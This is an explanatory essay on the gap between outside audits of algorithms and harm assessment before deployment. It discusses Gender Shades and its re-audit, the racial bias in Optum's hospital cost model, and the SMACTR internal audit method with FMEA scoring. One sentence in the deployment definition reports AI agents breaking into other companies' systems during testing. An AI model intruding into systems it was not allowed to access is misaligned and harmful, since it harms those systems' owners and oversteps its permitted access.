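# The accountability gap between outside audits of algorithms and harm assessment before deployment

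## What outside audits and inside assessments are, and where the gap between them lies

An algorithm audit is an independent check of an automated system against some standard, such as a law, a technical norm or the maker's own promises. The system might rank job applicants, match faces or decide which posts a person sees. Outsiders have made many of the best-known findings of bias in such systems, but usually after the systems were in use on real people. The maker's employees could examine a system before launch, but they work for the organisation that wants to launch it. The accountability gap is between the people who can examine a system early and those who are independent enough to hold its maker to account.

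Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, described the problem in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They wrote that external audits tend to come after a system has already harmed its users, while practitioners find it hard to identify the harm their own systems will do before launch. Ordinary quality testing helps little because it checks whether a system works, and a working system can still do harm, just as a power plant can run reliably while polluting its surroundings. When a fault surfaces later, engineers may be unable to trace it, because teams often leave requirements unwritten and a trained model blends its data so thoroughly that nobody can change one part without affecting the rest. A late audit can therefore show that a system treats some people worse without showing which decision caused it.

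### The terms

Accountability means being answerable for a system, its behaviour and its possible effects. An algorithm is not a legal or moral agent, so only the organisation behind it can be held accountable.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target, against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. The auditors need only be separate from the team that engineered the system, so employees can qualify. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who work at an auditing firm, add in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an audit should end in a verdict such as pass or fail. A risk or impact assessment has a more open-ended result, typically a ranked list of possible harms. A pre-deployment harm assessment is of this second kind. It is a documented attempt to say whom a system could hurt,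 how, how badly and how often, before anyone uses it on people.

Audits also differ by who carries them out:

- An external audit is an examination by people outside the organisation that builds or uses the system. Journalists, academics and regulators do these, and so do consultancies.
- A commissioned audit is an external audit that the audited organisation chooses and pays for.
- An internal audit is an examination by employees who are separate from the team that builds the system.

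The literature uses "internal" and "external" in conflicting ways, mostly because researchers disagree about how to classify auditors hired by the company they audit. HireVue, a vendor of software that assesses job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call such a firm an external auditor, while Birhane and colleagues call it internal because it has a contract with its target. For Lam and colleagues, the classification depends on how strict the safeguards against conflicts of interest are. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Outsider Oversight* that ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documents for only one assessment and did not independently test its data or models, which gives reason to worry about the audit's substance, however it is classified.

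It is useful to ask who picked and paid the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks arrangements from least to most independent: self-review, review by a second team in the same reporting line, an audit by a separate firm that the audited party pays, and an audit by someone whom another party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. The audited party pays for most third-party algorithmic audits today. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, setting standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and imposing a cooling-off period on people moving between industry and audit jobs. Internal and external audits can also overlap. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes co-sourcing, in which an in-house team controls the plan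 and method but brings in outside specialists for parts of the work.

Deployment is the point when a system first affects real people or outside systems. This can happen before public release. In August 2026, Techdirt discussed AI agents that broke into other companies' systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them.

### Where checks can enter a system's life

A system passes through roughly eight stages, and they differ a great deal in who can see anything.

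| Stage | Check from inside | Check from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idea | Ethical review of the intended use; first harm assessment | Rare, unless the maker invites it or a public body announces its plans |
| Data | Review of whom the data cover and where they came from | Audits of open datasets only |
| Training | Tests of intermediate versions; records of design choices | Almost none |
| Testing | Attempts to provoke failures; error rates by group | Commissioned audit or invited evaluation |
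| Launch | Decision to release, delay or cancel | Regulator's review, where a law provides for one |
| Use | Post-market monitoring; user complaints | Black-box tests, journalism, lawsuits |
| Update | Repeat of the earlier tests on the new version | Repeat of the black-box tests, if outsiders notice the change |
| Retirement | Decision to withdraw; preservation of records | Inquiry into past harm |

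Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Post-market monitoring means that the maker keeps collecting evidence about a system while it is in use.

Outsiders sometimes work around this gap by examining a stand-in for the product. One audit of Proctorio's exam-surveillance software examined OpenCV, the open-source software that the product relies on. This approach can give early warning, but the company can always reply that its product differs from the stand-in.

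Companies can hire outsiders to review a system before release, as Google did when the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility reviewed its celebrity face recognition. This seems to be the exception, since Birhane and colleagues found that the consultancies they studied typically audit after deployment. The delay comes from the conditions under which outsiders work rather than from the audit method. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor with black-box access can test a system before launch, and can test it on hypothetical cases.

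### Why outsiders come late

Outside auditors can't test a product until it exists and they know about it. According to Raji and colleagues in *Outsider Oversight*, organisations rarely disclose which algorithms they use, so outsiders learn of harm haphazardly, through social media or the press. People who suspect that an algorithm has wronged them often lack the vocabulary to describe the problem or the evidence to prove it. An investigation that starts from a complaint begins only after the suspected harm has occurred.

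Companies also guard training data and intermediate models as trade secrets, so most outside auditors have black-box access at best. With that access they can show that a face-matching system makes more errors on some faces, but not what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. How much deeper access improves an audit is a separate question, on which there is evidence from frontier AI companies.

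Some of the evidence does not exist before launch. For example, nobody can count the qualified applicants a hiring tool rejects until the tool is in use. Test data can stand in for those outcomes, but the tool's maker usually holds both the test data and, later, the outcome data.

Funding is another difficulty, because the party most willing to pay for an audit is often the one being audited. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central pool rather than by the firms they inspected. The trial is from another industry, but it is much better evidence than any available from AI auditing. Auditors who take no money from their targets, such as newspapers and charities, rely on donors and choose cases based on the concerns of the people they serve, so their audits also tend to come after something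 has gone wrong.

Legal risk slows the work further. New York University researchers who studied how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist order. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. They observed that many researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Conditions have improved somewhat. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a framework that companies can use to offer similar protection to people who test AI. Neither step requires a company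 to give outsiders access to a system before release.

### Why insiders stay silent

Internal auditors can examine the code, data and design documents and talk to the engineers before launch, but they share an interest with the teams they examine. Raji and colleagues conceded this in 2020 and warned that an audit could become an exercise in reputation management. That fear was reasonable, given the cases *Outsider Oversight* cites. Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Public bodies have a similar problem. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) cautions that auditors inside a government agency may share the blind spots of the teams they review.

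*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest evidence on working conditions, reviewing 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. More than 120 of those studies mention that companies often put work on fairness, safety or privacy behind other development work. One competing priority is speed to market, which is hard to reconcile with internal audits because they are slow by design. In one of the older studies, practitioners were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias.

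In-house practice has improved since about 2023. Recent studies describe in-house routines for fairness testing, oversight boards, and risk thresholds that a product must meet before deployment. I would treat this improvement with some caution, because the evidence is largely what practitioners say about their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

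Employees who raise concerns often have no authority to stop a launch. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study, found that ethics workers in technology companies rely on influence and personal charisma instead of formal power, at considerable risk to themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found internal audit almost entirely absent from leading AI companies' safety frameworks at the end of 2025. Companies rarely publish even good internal work, and outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

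### How a legal duty could close the gap

A law can oblige a company to admit an outsider before launch. It can also oblige the company to look for harm itself and show the findings to someone with the power to refuse. A lifecycle audit requirement is a binding duty to assess or audit a system before use and again while it is in use. For such a duty to reduce harm, five things have to go right in sequence:

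1. The law covers the system. Legislators have to define a class of systems, and a label as broad as "automated decision system" gives an auditor little idea of what to examine.
2. The organisation obeys. In finance, hiring and healthcare, Deng and colleagues found, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.
3. The audit measures the real harm. Critics have faulted Twitter, Facebook and HireVue for concentrating on fairness while neglecting privacy, misinformation or whether the product works. Measurement can also be unreliable: in one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code.
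4. Someone acts on the result. Birhane and colleagues found that AI audits seldom lead to recalls, redesigns or bans. There are exceptions, among them the British legal non-profit Foxglove, whose work contributed to the reversal of an algorithm that graded school-leavers.
5. Harm falls. A study of restaurant grading in ten US jurisdictions found inflated and inconsistent grades, and one new scheme drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

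The law fails if any link breaks. As an illustration, if each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A law with no glaring defect could therefore still have little effect.

A weak audit can also do harm. Using one to make a system look sound is called audit washing, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes how powerful interests can use it to create an impression of accountability. Even a sound method can be misused this way. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under a civil-liberties group's test method, but its accuracy did not address the legal objections to how it had gathered its photographs.

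*Outsider Oversight* draws on audits in finance, food and medicine to identify five design choices that could strengthen outside audits: how to select targets and set the scope, how to keep auditors independent, what access to give them, what professional standards to impose, and what must happen after the audit. The evidence for each is uneven, and the choices may depend on one another. For instance, access may matter only when the auditor is independent.

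Five questions show how a particular check fared, whether a law required it or not:

- When did the check come, relative to the first harm?
- What access did the checker have?
- What did the checker measure?
- Who could stop the system?
- What changed?

The hardest question to answer about an audit is often what it changed. An academic audit's effect is rarely obvious at publication and may take years to emerge, and a company that fixes its product after a critical audit may have been planning to do so anyway.

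## Two outside audits of products already in use: facial analysis and hospital care

Researchers have rarely measured what an audit changed. Gender Shades, an audit of facial-analysis software, is an exception, because one of its two authors tested the same products again fifteen months later. The software labels a photographed face "male" or "female". Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++, each sold their own version to developers, who could build it into their products.

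In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether the facial analysis products' labels were equally accurate for everyone. They had only black-box access. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, part of one of the audited companies, but the test needed no inside access.

### The parliamentarians' faces

Existing collections of test photographs were of little use. One author labelled two of them by skin type and found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2% of Adience, a collection for testing sex and age labels. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, so software could fail on most of them and still get a high overall score.

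Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). They chose these parliaments because many of their members are women, the skin colours of the African and European populations lie near opposite ends of the human range, and the portraits were free to use. They sorted faces by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones. A surgical dermatologist made the final decision on each face's skin type, using dermatology's six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set.

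They ran the test in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of each group that received the wrong label.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. Overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, did not show this disparity, and a company could have cited such a figure as evidence that its product was ready for sale.

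The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the result. The audit checked this using only the South African members, whose portraits had consistent lighting and poses and whose skin types varied most. In this group, Microsoft's product made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The other two products also did worst on darker-skinned women.

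The cause of the gap in accuracy is less certain than its existence. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) examined how far features such as hair affect the label. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes later experiments in which skin type by itself had a minimal effect. The errors are no smaller for the women concerned, whatever the cause, but a company could not be sure of fixing them just by adjusting for skin colour.

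Buolamwini and Gebru report that the three products were on sale in spring 2017 but give no launch dates, so the audit does not show how long after launch it took place. They measured errors on parliamentarians' portraits, not harm to people whom a finished product had misjudged, so the date of the first harm is also unknown.

### The re-audit

The authors told the companies before the public, much as security researchers do with software flaws. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to all three companies with the company names removed. The New York Times covered the findings on 9 February 2018 and named the companies. IBM released a new version 66 days after the warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

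In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits. They added Amazon, which by then offered its Rekognition software to police forces, and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. The next table shows the gap in percentage points between each product's best and worst group.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
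| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

The named companies' error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos mislabelled 22.5%, but neither made errors on lighter-skinned men.

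This is fairly good evidence, but not proof, that naming companies in an audit leads them to improve. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving from a worse starting point. Five companies are a small sample, and Gender Shades did not choose at random which ones to name. Kairos doesn't fit the simplest explanation well, because its founder had responded publicly to Gender Shades and taken the problem seriously, yet its product still did badly.

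Companies may also have improved their results on the audit's test more than they improved their products. Buolamwini and Gebru had not released their portraits, but their paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, against the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. The rates differ because IBM counted only answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. A customer who doesn't set such a threshold would get results closer to the auditors' figure.

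In June 2018, Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test data, started collecting new photographs with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier. It said these changes had reduced errors for people with darker skin by up to twenty times. Hanna Wallach, a senior researcher at Microsoft, mentioned discussions about how to test systems internally before deployment, which suggests that the company did not yet routinely test for this kind of error. To diversify its own data, IBM assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

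Amazon disputed the re-audit. Buolamwini told reporters that she had sent the company early results seven months before publication and had heard nothing back, according to SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*. After publication, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the research "misleading" in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Matt Wood, a general manager there, objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which assigns attributes to a face, and not facial recognition, which matches a face to a person, according to WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*. VentureBeat reported that Amazon also pointed to a significant update in November 2018, three months after the re-audit.

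Wood is right that errors in facial analysis don't establish errors in facial recognition. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 recognition algorithms in 2019 and found similar disparities. When the software judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

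The companies' larger decisions came in June 2020, during racial justice protests in the United States. IBM left the face-recognition market and shut down its service. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not provide its product to police until a federal law governed the technology. Campaigners and legislators had cited Gender Shades in their letters to companies and agencies, so the audit probably contributed, but there is no good way to separate its effect from that of the protests.

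Later tests show uneven progress. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) found that Microsoft's service labelled 98.22% of unaltered photographs correctly. On pictures of cricketers from richer countries, the disparity in accuracy ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Megvii's Face++, so Megvii's improvement on the parliamentary portraits may not have carried over fully to other photographs. By the time of *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), Microsoft's service no longer offered sex labels, while Amazon's still did. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) builds on both audits and applies the same method to newer products, measuring skin tone and gender in the faces that Google's and OpenAI's image generators produce.

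### The hospital algorithm

The second audit examined software that helped American hospitals decide which patients should get extra care. Many hospitals run programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments, but places are expensive, so hospitals have to choose who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the audited product as Impact Pro, one of the largest of these tools, sold by the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary Optum.

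Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software had disadvantaged Black patients without using race at all:

1. It took a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. Race was not among the inputs.
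2. From these it predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was a proxy label, meaning the quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of the one they care about, which here was the patient's need for care.
3. The hospital ranked patients by the prediction. It automatically identified those in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.
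4. Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, by $1,801 a year on average for the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but poverty, transport, work and distrust of doctors can all keep people from care, and doctors may treat Black patients differently.
5. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8.

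The software predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The unfairness came from the developers' choice to predict cost, so a more accurate version of the same model would have been just as unfair.

The number of Black patients the software should have selected depends on the correction used. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold for automatic identification. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by swapping healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%, the study's best-known figure, but no programme selected patients this way. The swaps also relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which a hospital can't know in advance.

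In a second experiment, closer to what a developer could do, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The illness model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with a top group that accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. That loss seems small for a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients.

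The researchers contacted the developer only after they had finished the analysis. The developer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers kept working with the developer without pay and hoped to see the change in a future version.

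Optum was less accommodating in public. It thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. It argued that cost was one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. At this hospital, at least, doctors corrected little of the algorithm's racial bias. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

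On 25 October 2019, the day the paper appeared in print, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as the Star Tribune reported. The model did predict cost well, but the fault was that it had been designed to predict cost rather than patients' need for care.

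Obermeyer and colleagues also do not say when any hospital first used the product, but the scores they studied come from 2013 to 2015, so it had been used on patients for at least four years before publication. The journal received the paper in March 2019 and published it seven months later. It is unclear how the New York inquiry ended, or whether hospitals ever received the corrected version.

### What each kind of access allowed

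Buolamwini and Gebru showed that three products failed on darker-skinned women, but could only guess why. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health, which let them find the cause, rule out alternatives and test a repair. Outsiders who audit how platforms deliver advertisements are usually in the same position as Buolamwini and Gebru.

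The richer access came from the hospital, a customer of the developer, which held both the scores and the medical records. The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished, took none of its money, and were not bound by any confidentiality agreement that limited what they could publish. Several of them worked at hospitals or medical schools, so an outsider without such ties may not be able to get the same access. But the audit shows that an auditor can have both deep access and independence when someone other than the developer holds the evidence.

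An advantage of black-box access is that other people can repeat the test. Raji and Buolamwini could retest facial analysis services in 2018 to see what had changed, and another team could test some of the same services years later. But patient records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues could release only their code and an artificial dataset that imitates the real one. An outsider who wanted to know whether Optum had fixed its product would have to find another hospital willing to share its records.

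More access also did not lead to more change. Gender Shades, which had less access, led to new versions of three products within about six months, while the hospital study led to a promising experiment. Publicity and competition may explain this, because Gender Shades compared three rival companies by name, while the hospital study did not name the algorithm's developer. Neither group of auditors could stop a product. The makers could in both cases, and in the second, so could hospitals and, to some extent, the regulators in New York.

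### Could insiders have found the faults first?

A useful test of the face products before launch would have measured how often the software mislabeled people of each combination of sex and skin type. The companies have not published what test data they held, but suitable photographs were publicly available. The Adience dataset, public since 2014, had sex labels but no skin-type labels, which one of the auditors added herself. It contained about 160 darker-skinned women and roughly 900 lighter-skinned men. At the error rates in Gender Shades, a company would have expected between 34 and 56 mistakes on the women and no more than about seven on the men. A lack of data therefore probably did not prevent such a test, at least for a company the size of Microsoft or IBM.

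The hospital software needed a test of whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick. The developer ran this test on its own records after outsiders raised the question. The software already used diagnoses as inputs, but it is unknown whether the developer could have linked those records to race before the first sale. Milliman, a consultancy that sells competing risk scores, ran the same test on two of its own models in 2020 and reported no sign of racial bias. A vendor's favourable test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but this one shows that insiders can run the check.

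A serious objection to this reasoning is that a fault looks easier to foresee once someone has found it. Predicting cost did not look like a mistake at the time. Obermeyer and colleagues call it a reasonable choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar models. In 2016 outside experts at the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, but they measured the wrong thing, which was how well the algorithms predicted cost. An obvious fairness test, comparing predicted with actual cost for each race, would also have missed the fault.

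The earlier evidence on faces was also mixed. A 2012 study claimed that ethnicity had no effect on sex classification, though it sorted people only into Caucasian and non-Caucasian. NIST's 2015 evaluation used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity and included no country in Africa or the Caribbean. A team assessing a product before launch also faces hundreds of possible questions, although later readers remember only the ones that exposed a problem.

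The objection seems weak for the face products. A team only had to break its error rates down by group, without guessing which group would fare worst, and earlier findings gave it reason to do so. NIST had reported in 2015 that nine algorithms all did worse on women's faces than on men's, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. A 2012 study had found that recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and adults under 30.

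The argument that the harm was hard to foresee is stronger for the hospital software, because a team would have had to question what the software was built to predict. Even so, researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. A health economist would probably have seen the danger, but a software engineer might well have missed it. An exercise such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways a system can fail and ranks them by severity and likelihood, would have helped only if someone who knew about the spending gap had taken part.

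Neither audit could establish whether an employee had raised these questions before launch. If nobody had, the companies needed a better method for finding harm. If someone had raised them and lost the argument, a better method would have changed little unless that person also had the power to delay the product.

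## An audit run inside the company before launch: the SMACTR proposal

In January 2020 Raji and eight co-authors, including Gebru, proposed a method that a company's own employees could use to look for harm before launch. Gebru had co-written the first audit of facial-analysis software, and Raji the second. The method was called SMACTR, after its five stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. A dedicated audit team would examine a product while other employees were still building it. The team would have the access that outsiders lack, and would report to the company's leaders, who could change, delay or abandon the product.

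The auditors measure the product against ethical principles that the company has announced. At least 63 initiatives had published principles for AI by 2019, and critics complained that these were vague and hard to hold anyone to. Raji and colleagues used such principles anyway because no common standard existed. They treated each way of breaking a principle as a risk that auditors could test for. They also wanted auditors to follow a fixed procedure so that product teams would respect the result. They cited international tax surveys, which had found that a fixed and vetted method was one of the most effective ways to get companies to accept an audit.

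The SMACTR paper illustrates its method with a fictional consultancy, Company X, that builds AI for clients and has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to real tools researchers and journalists had already studied. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants the camera to take a picture when the customer smiles.

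### What SMACTR borrows from older industries

Most of the tools come from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Raji and colleagues took three practices from the airline industry, which has about one accident per two million commercial flights. The first is the design checklist. They suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, and advise against yes/no questions because people can tick them without thinking. The second is traceability, the ability to follow a design decision back to the requirement behind it, which AI teams often struggle to do. The third is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which began in a US military procedure of 1949 and reached the car industry through Ford in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA on the ethical risks of large AI products.

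SMACTR borrows the idea of intended use from medical-device makers. A tongue depressor and a popsicle stick are much the same piece of wood, but only the tongue depressor is a medical device, because of what its maker says it is for. Similarly, an image-recognition algorithm carries little risk when it is used to detect cats and a great deal when it is used to detect tumours. American device makers also had to keep a design history file, a running record of a product's requirements, reviews, tests and changes, and an analysis of the product's hazards, which they updated as new ones were found. SMACTR has a version of the design history file for algorithms.

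The proposal models auditors' access on finance, where internal auditors can normally see any record and question any employee, and the head of audit decides how much evidence is enough. These practices developed slowly. When companies first automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer". Companies built stronger controls into the systems only after a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s.

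The procedure fits AI development imperfectly. Aerospace and medical-device companies still rely heavily on written requirements, which give an auditor something to check the product against, while AI teams tend to build quickly and revise often. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, which leaves little time for such a slow audit.

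### The five stages

The table shows who does the work at each stage and what it is for.

| Stage | Who does the work | Main documents | Decision they inform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Auditors, using the product team's plans | Ethical review; social impact assessment | Whether the use is acceptable, and which harms to look for |
| Mapping | Auditors, with help from staff they interview | Stakeholder map; interview transcripts; first FMEA | Which risks to test first |
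| Artifact Collection | Product team supplies records; auditors check them | Audit checklist; model cards; datasheets | Whether there is enough evidence to go on |
| Testing | Auditors | Test results; ethical risk chart | Which risks need action |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers | Mitigation plan; design history file; audit report | Whether to launch, change, delay or cancel |

During Scoping, the auditors read the product team's requirements and review the ethics of the intended use, including whom it is likely to affect and how. They hardly touch the system itself. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because engineers may not notice their own assumptions, and suggest that reviewers make a first judgement and then ask whether they might regret it. The social impact assessment covers what the product could do to people's health,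 property, communities and political life, and how much the setting could worsen a harm. At this stage the photo booth looks nearly harmless, because the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed or excluded customer, while a mistake by the child-abuse tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

In the Mapping stage, the auditors record who is working on the product and what each person contributes, so that the company can later trace responsibility. They then interview these people. The interviews matter because decisions that are each sensible can still combine badly, and because choices about values often look like technical settings. For example, the child-abuse tool has to balance two kinds of error whose relative harm an accuracy score can't measure: false alarms, which overwhelm staff and may separate families who could have recovered, and missed cases, which may leave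 a child injured or dead.

Mapping also shows that the booth's design excludes some customers even if the software works as its developers intended. A smile detector will tend to fail people whose expressions differ from the ones it was trained on, such as some autistic people, or those from cultures where it is customary to look serious in photographs.

Artifact Collection is mostly a search for paperwork. The records may be scattered across teams or may never have existed, in which case the auditors can require the product team to write them or write them themselves. Two kinds of document matter most:

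- A model card describes a trained model: how its developers built it, what they assumed, what uses they intended and how well it works for different groups of people.
- A datasheet describes a dataset: where the data came from, how someone collected them, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of doing so, and whether they concern people. The name comes from the sheets that accompany electronic components.

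The booth's smile detector was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Its datasheet shows that 58.1% of the people are women, which seems fairly balanced, but that 77.8% are 45 or younger, so the auditors would have reason to check whether the booth works for older customers. The model card lists a possible misuse, treating a smile as evidence that someone is happy. Raji and colleagues filled in these documents and worked through the complete method only for the booth, not for the harder case.

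In the Testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the risks that the FMEA ranked highest. They might show the smile detector pictures designed to confuse it. They might also run invented profiles through the child-abuse tool, varying details that correlate with race or poverty to see whether the result changes. They then rate each risk as high, mid or low on the ethical risk chart, which combines likelihood with severity. The likelihood comes from the tests, and the severity from the earlier assessments and interviews. Both products carry a privacy risk, since one uses children's records and the other uses faces. The booth also has a fairness problem, because the detector works less well for some groups.

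In the Reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a mitigation plan with the engineers. For the booth, Company X could retrain the detector on a wider range of faces, turn on the smile trigger only after a customer agrees to it on the screen, and explain how it stores the pictures. The booth can launch after these changes. The child-abuse tool might stall or never launch, because the company may doubt both the ethics of using it and its own ability to make the fixes.

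The design history file gathers all these documents so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions, and the audit report summarises them. But SMACTR has no threshold for how bad a result must be before a company should cancel. For example, it doesn't specify how close to equally well a classifier must work for different groups. Raji and colleagues point out that safety engineers usually set a tolerable level of risk in advance, and they hope that people working on AI ethics will find something similar. Until that happens, a company's leaders can read an alarming report, call the remaining risk acceptable, and launch without breaking any rule of the method. Under the proposal, the auditors can advise against a launch but cannot veto it.

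### Ranking the risks with FMEA

FMEA starts with the parts of a product or the steps of a process. For each one, a team lists the ways it could fail, the causes and the effects. The team then ranks the failures to decide which to deal with first. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that this ranking belongs to an extension called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, but many people use "FMEA" for both.

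The usual method gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). Multiplying them gives a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team attends to the highest numbers first.

The following example uses two possible failures of the photo booth. The scores are invented for illustration and do not come from Raji and colleagues.

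| Failure | S | O | D | S × O × D | S × O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The booth misses a customer's smile | 5 | 6 | 8 | 240 | 30 |
| The booth stores children's faces without consent | 8 | 4 | 3 | 96 | 32 |

*Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic* labels a severity of 5 "moderate" and 8 "extreme". The missed smile gets a high score for difficulty of detection because a customer who gets no picture may walk away, and the company would have no record of it. Stored faces are easier to detect because anyone who inspects the storage will see them.

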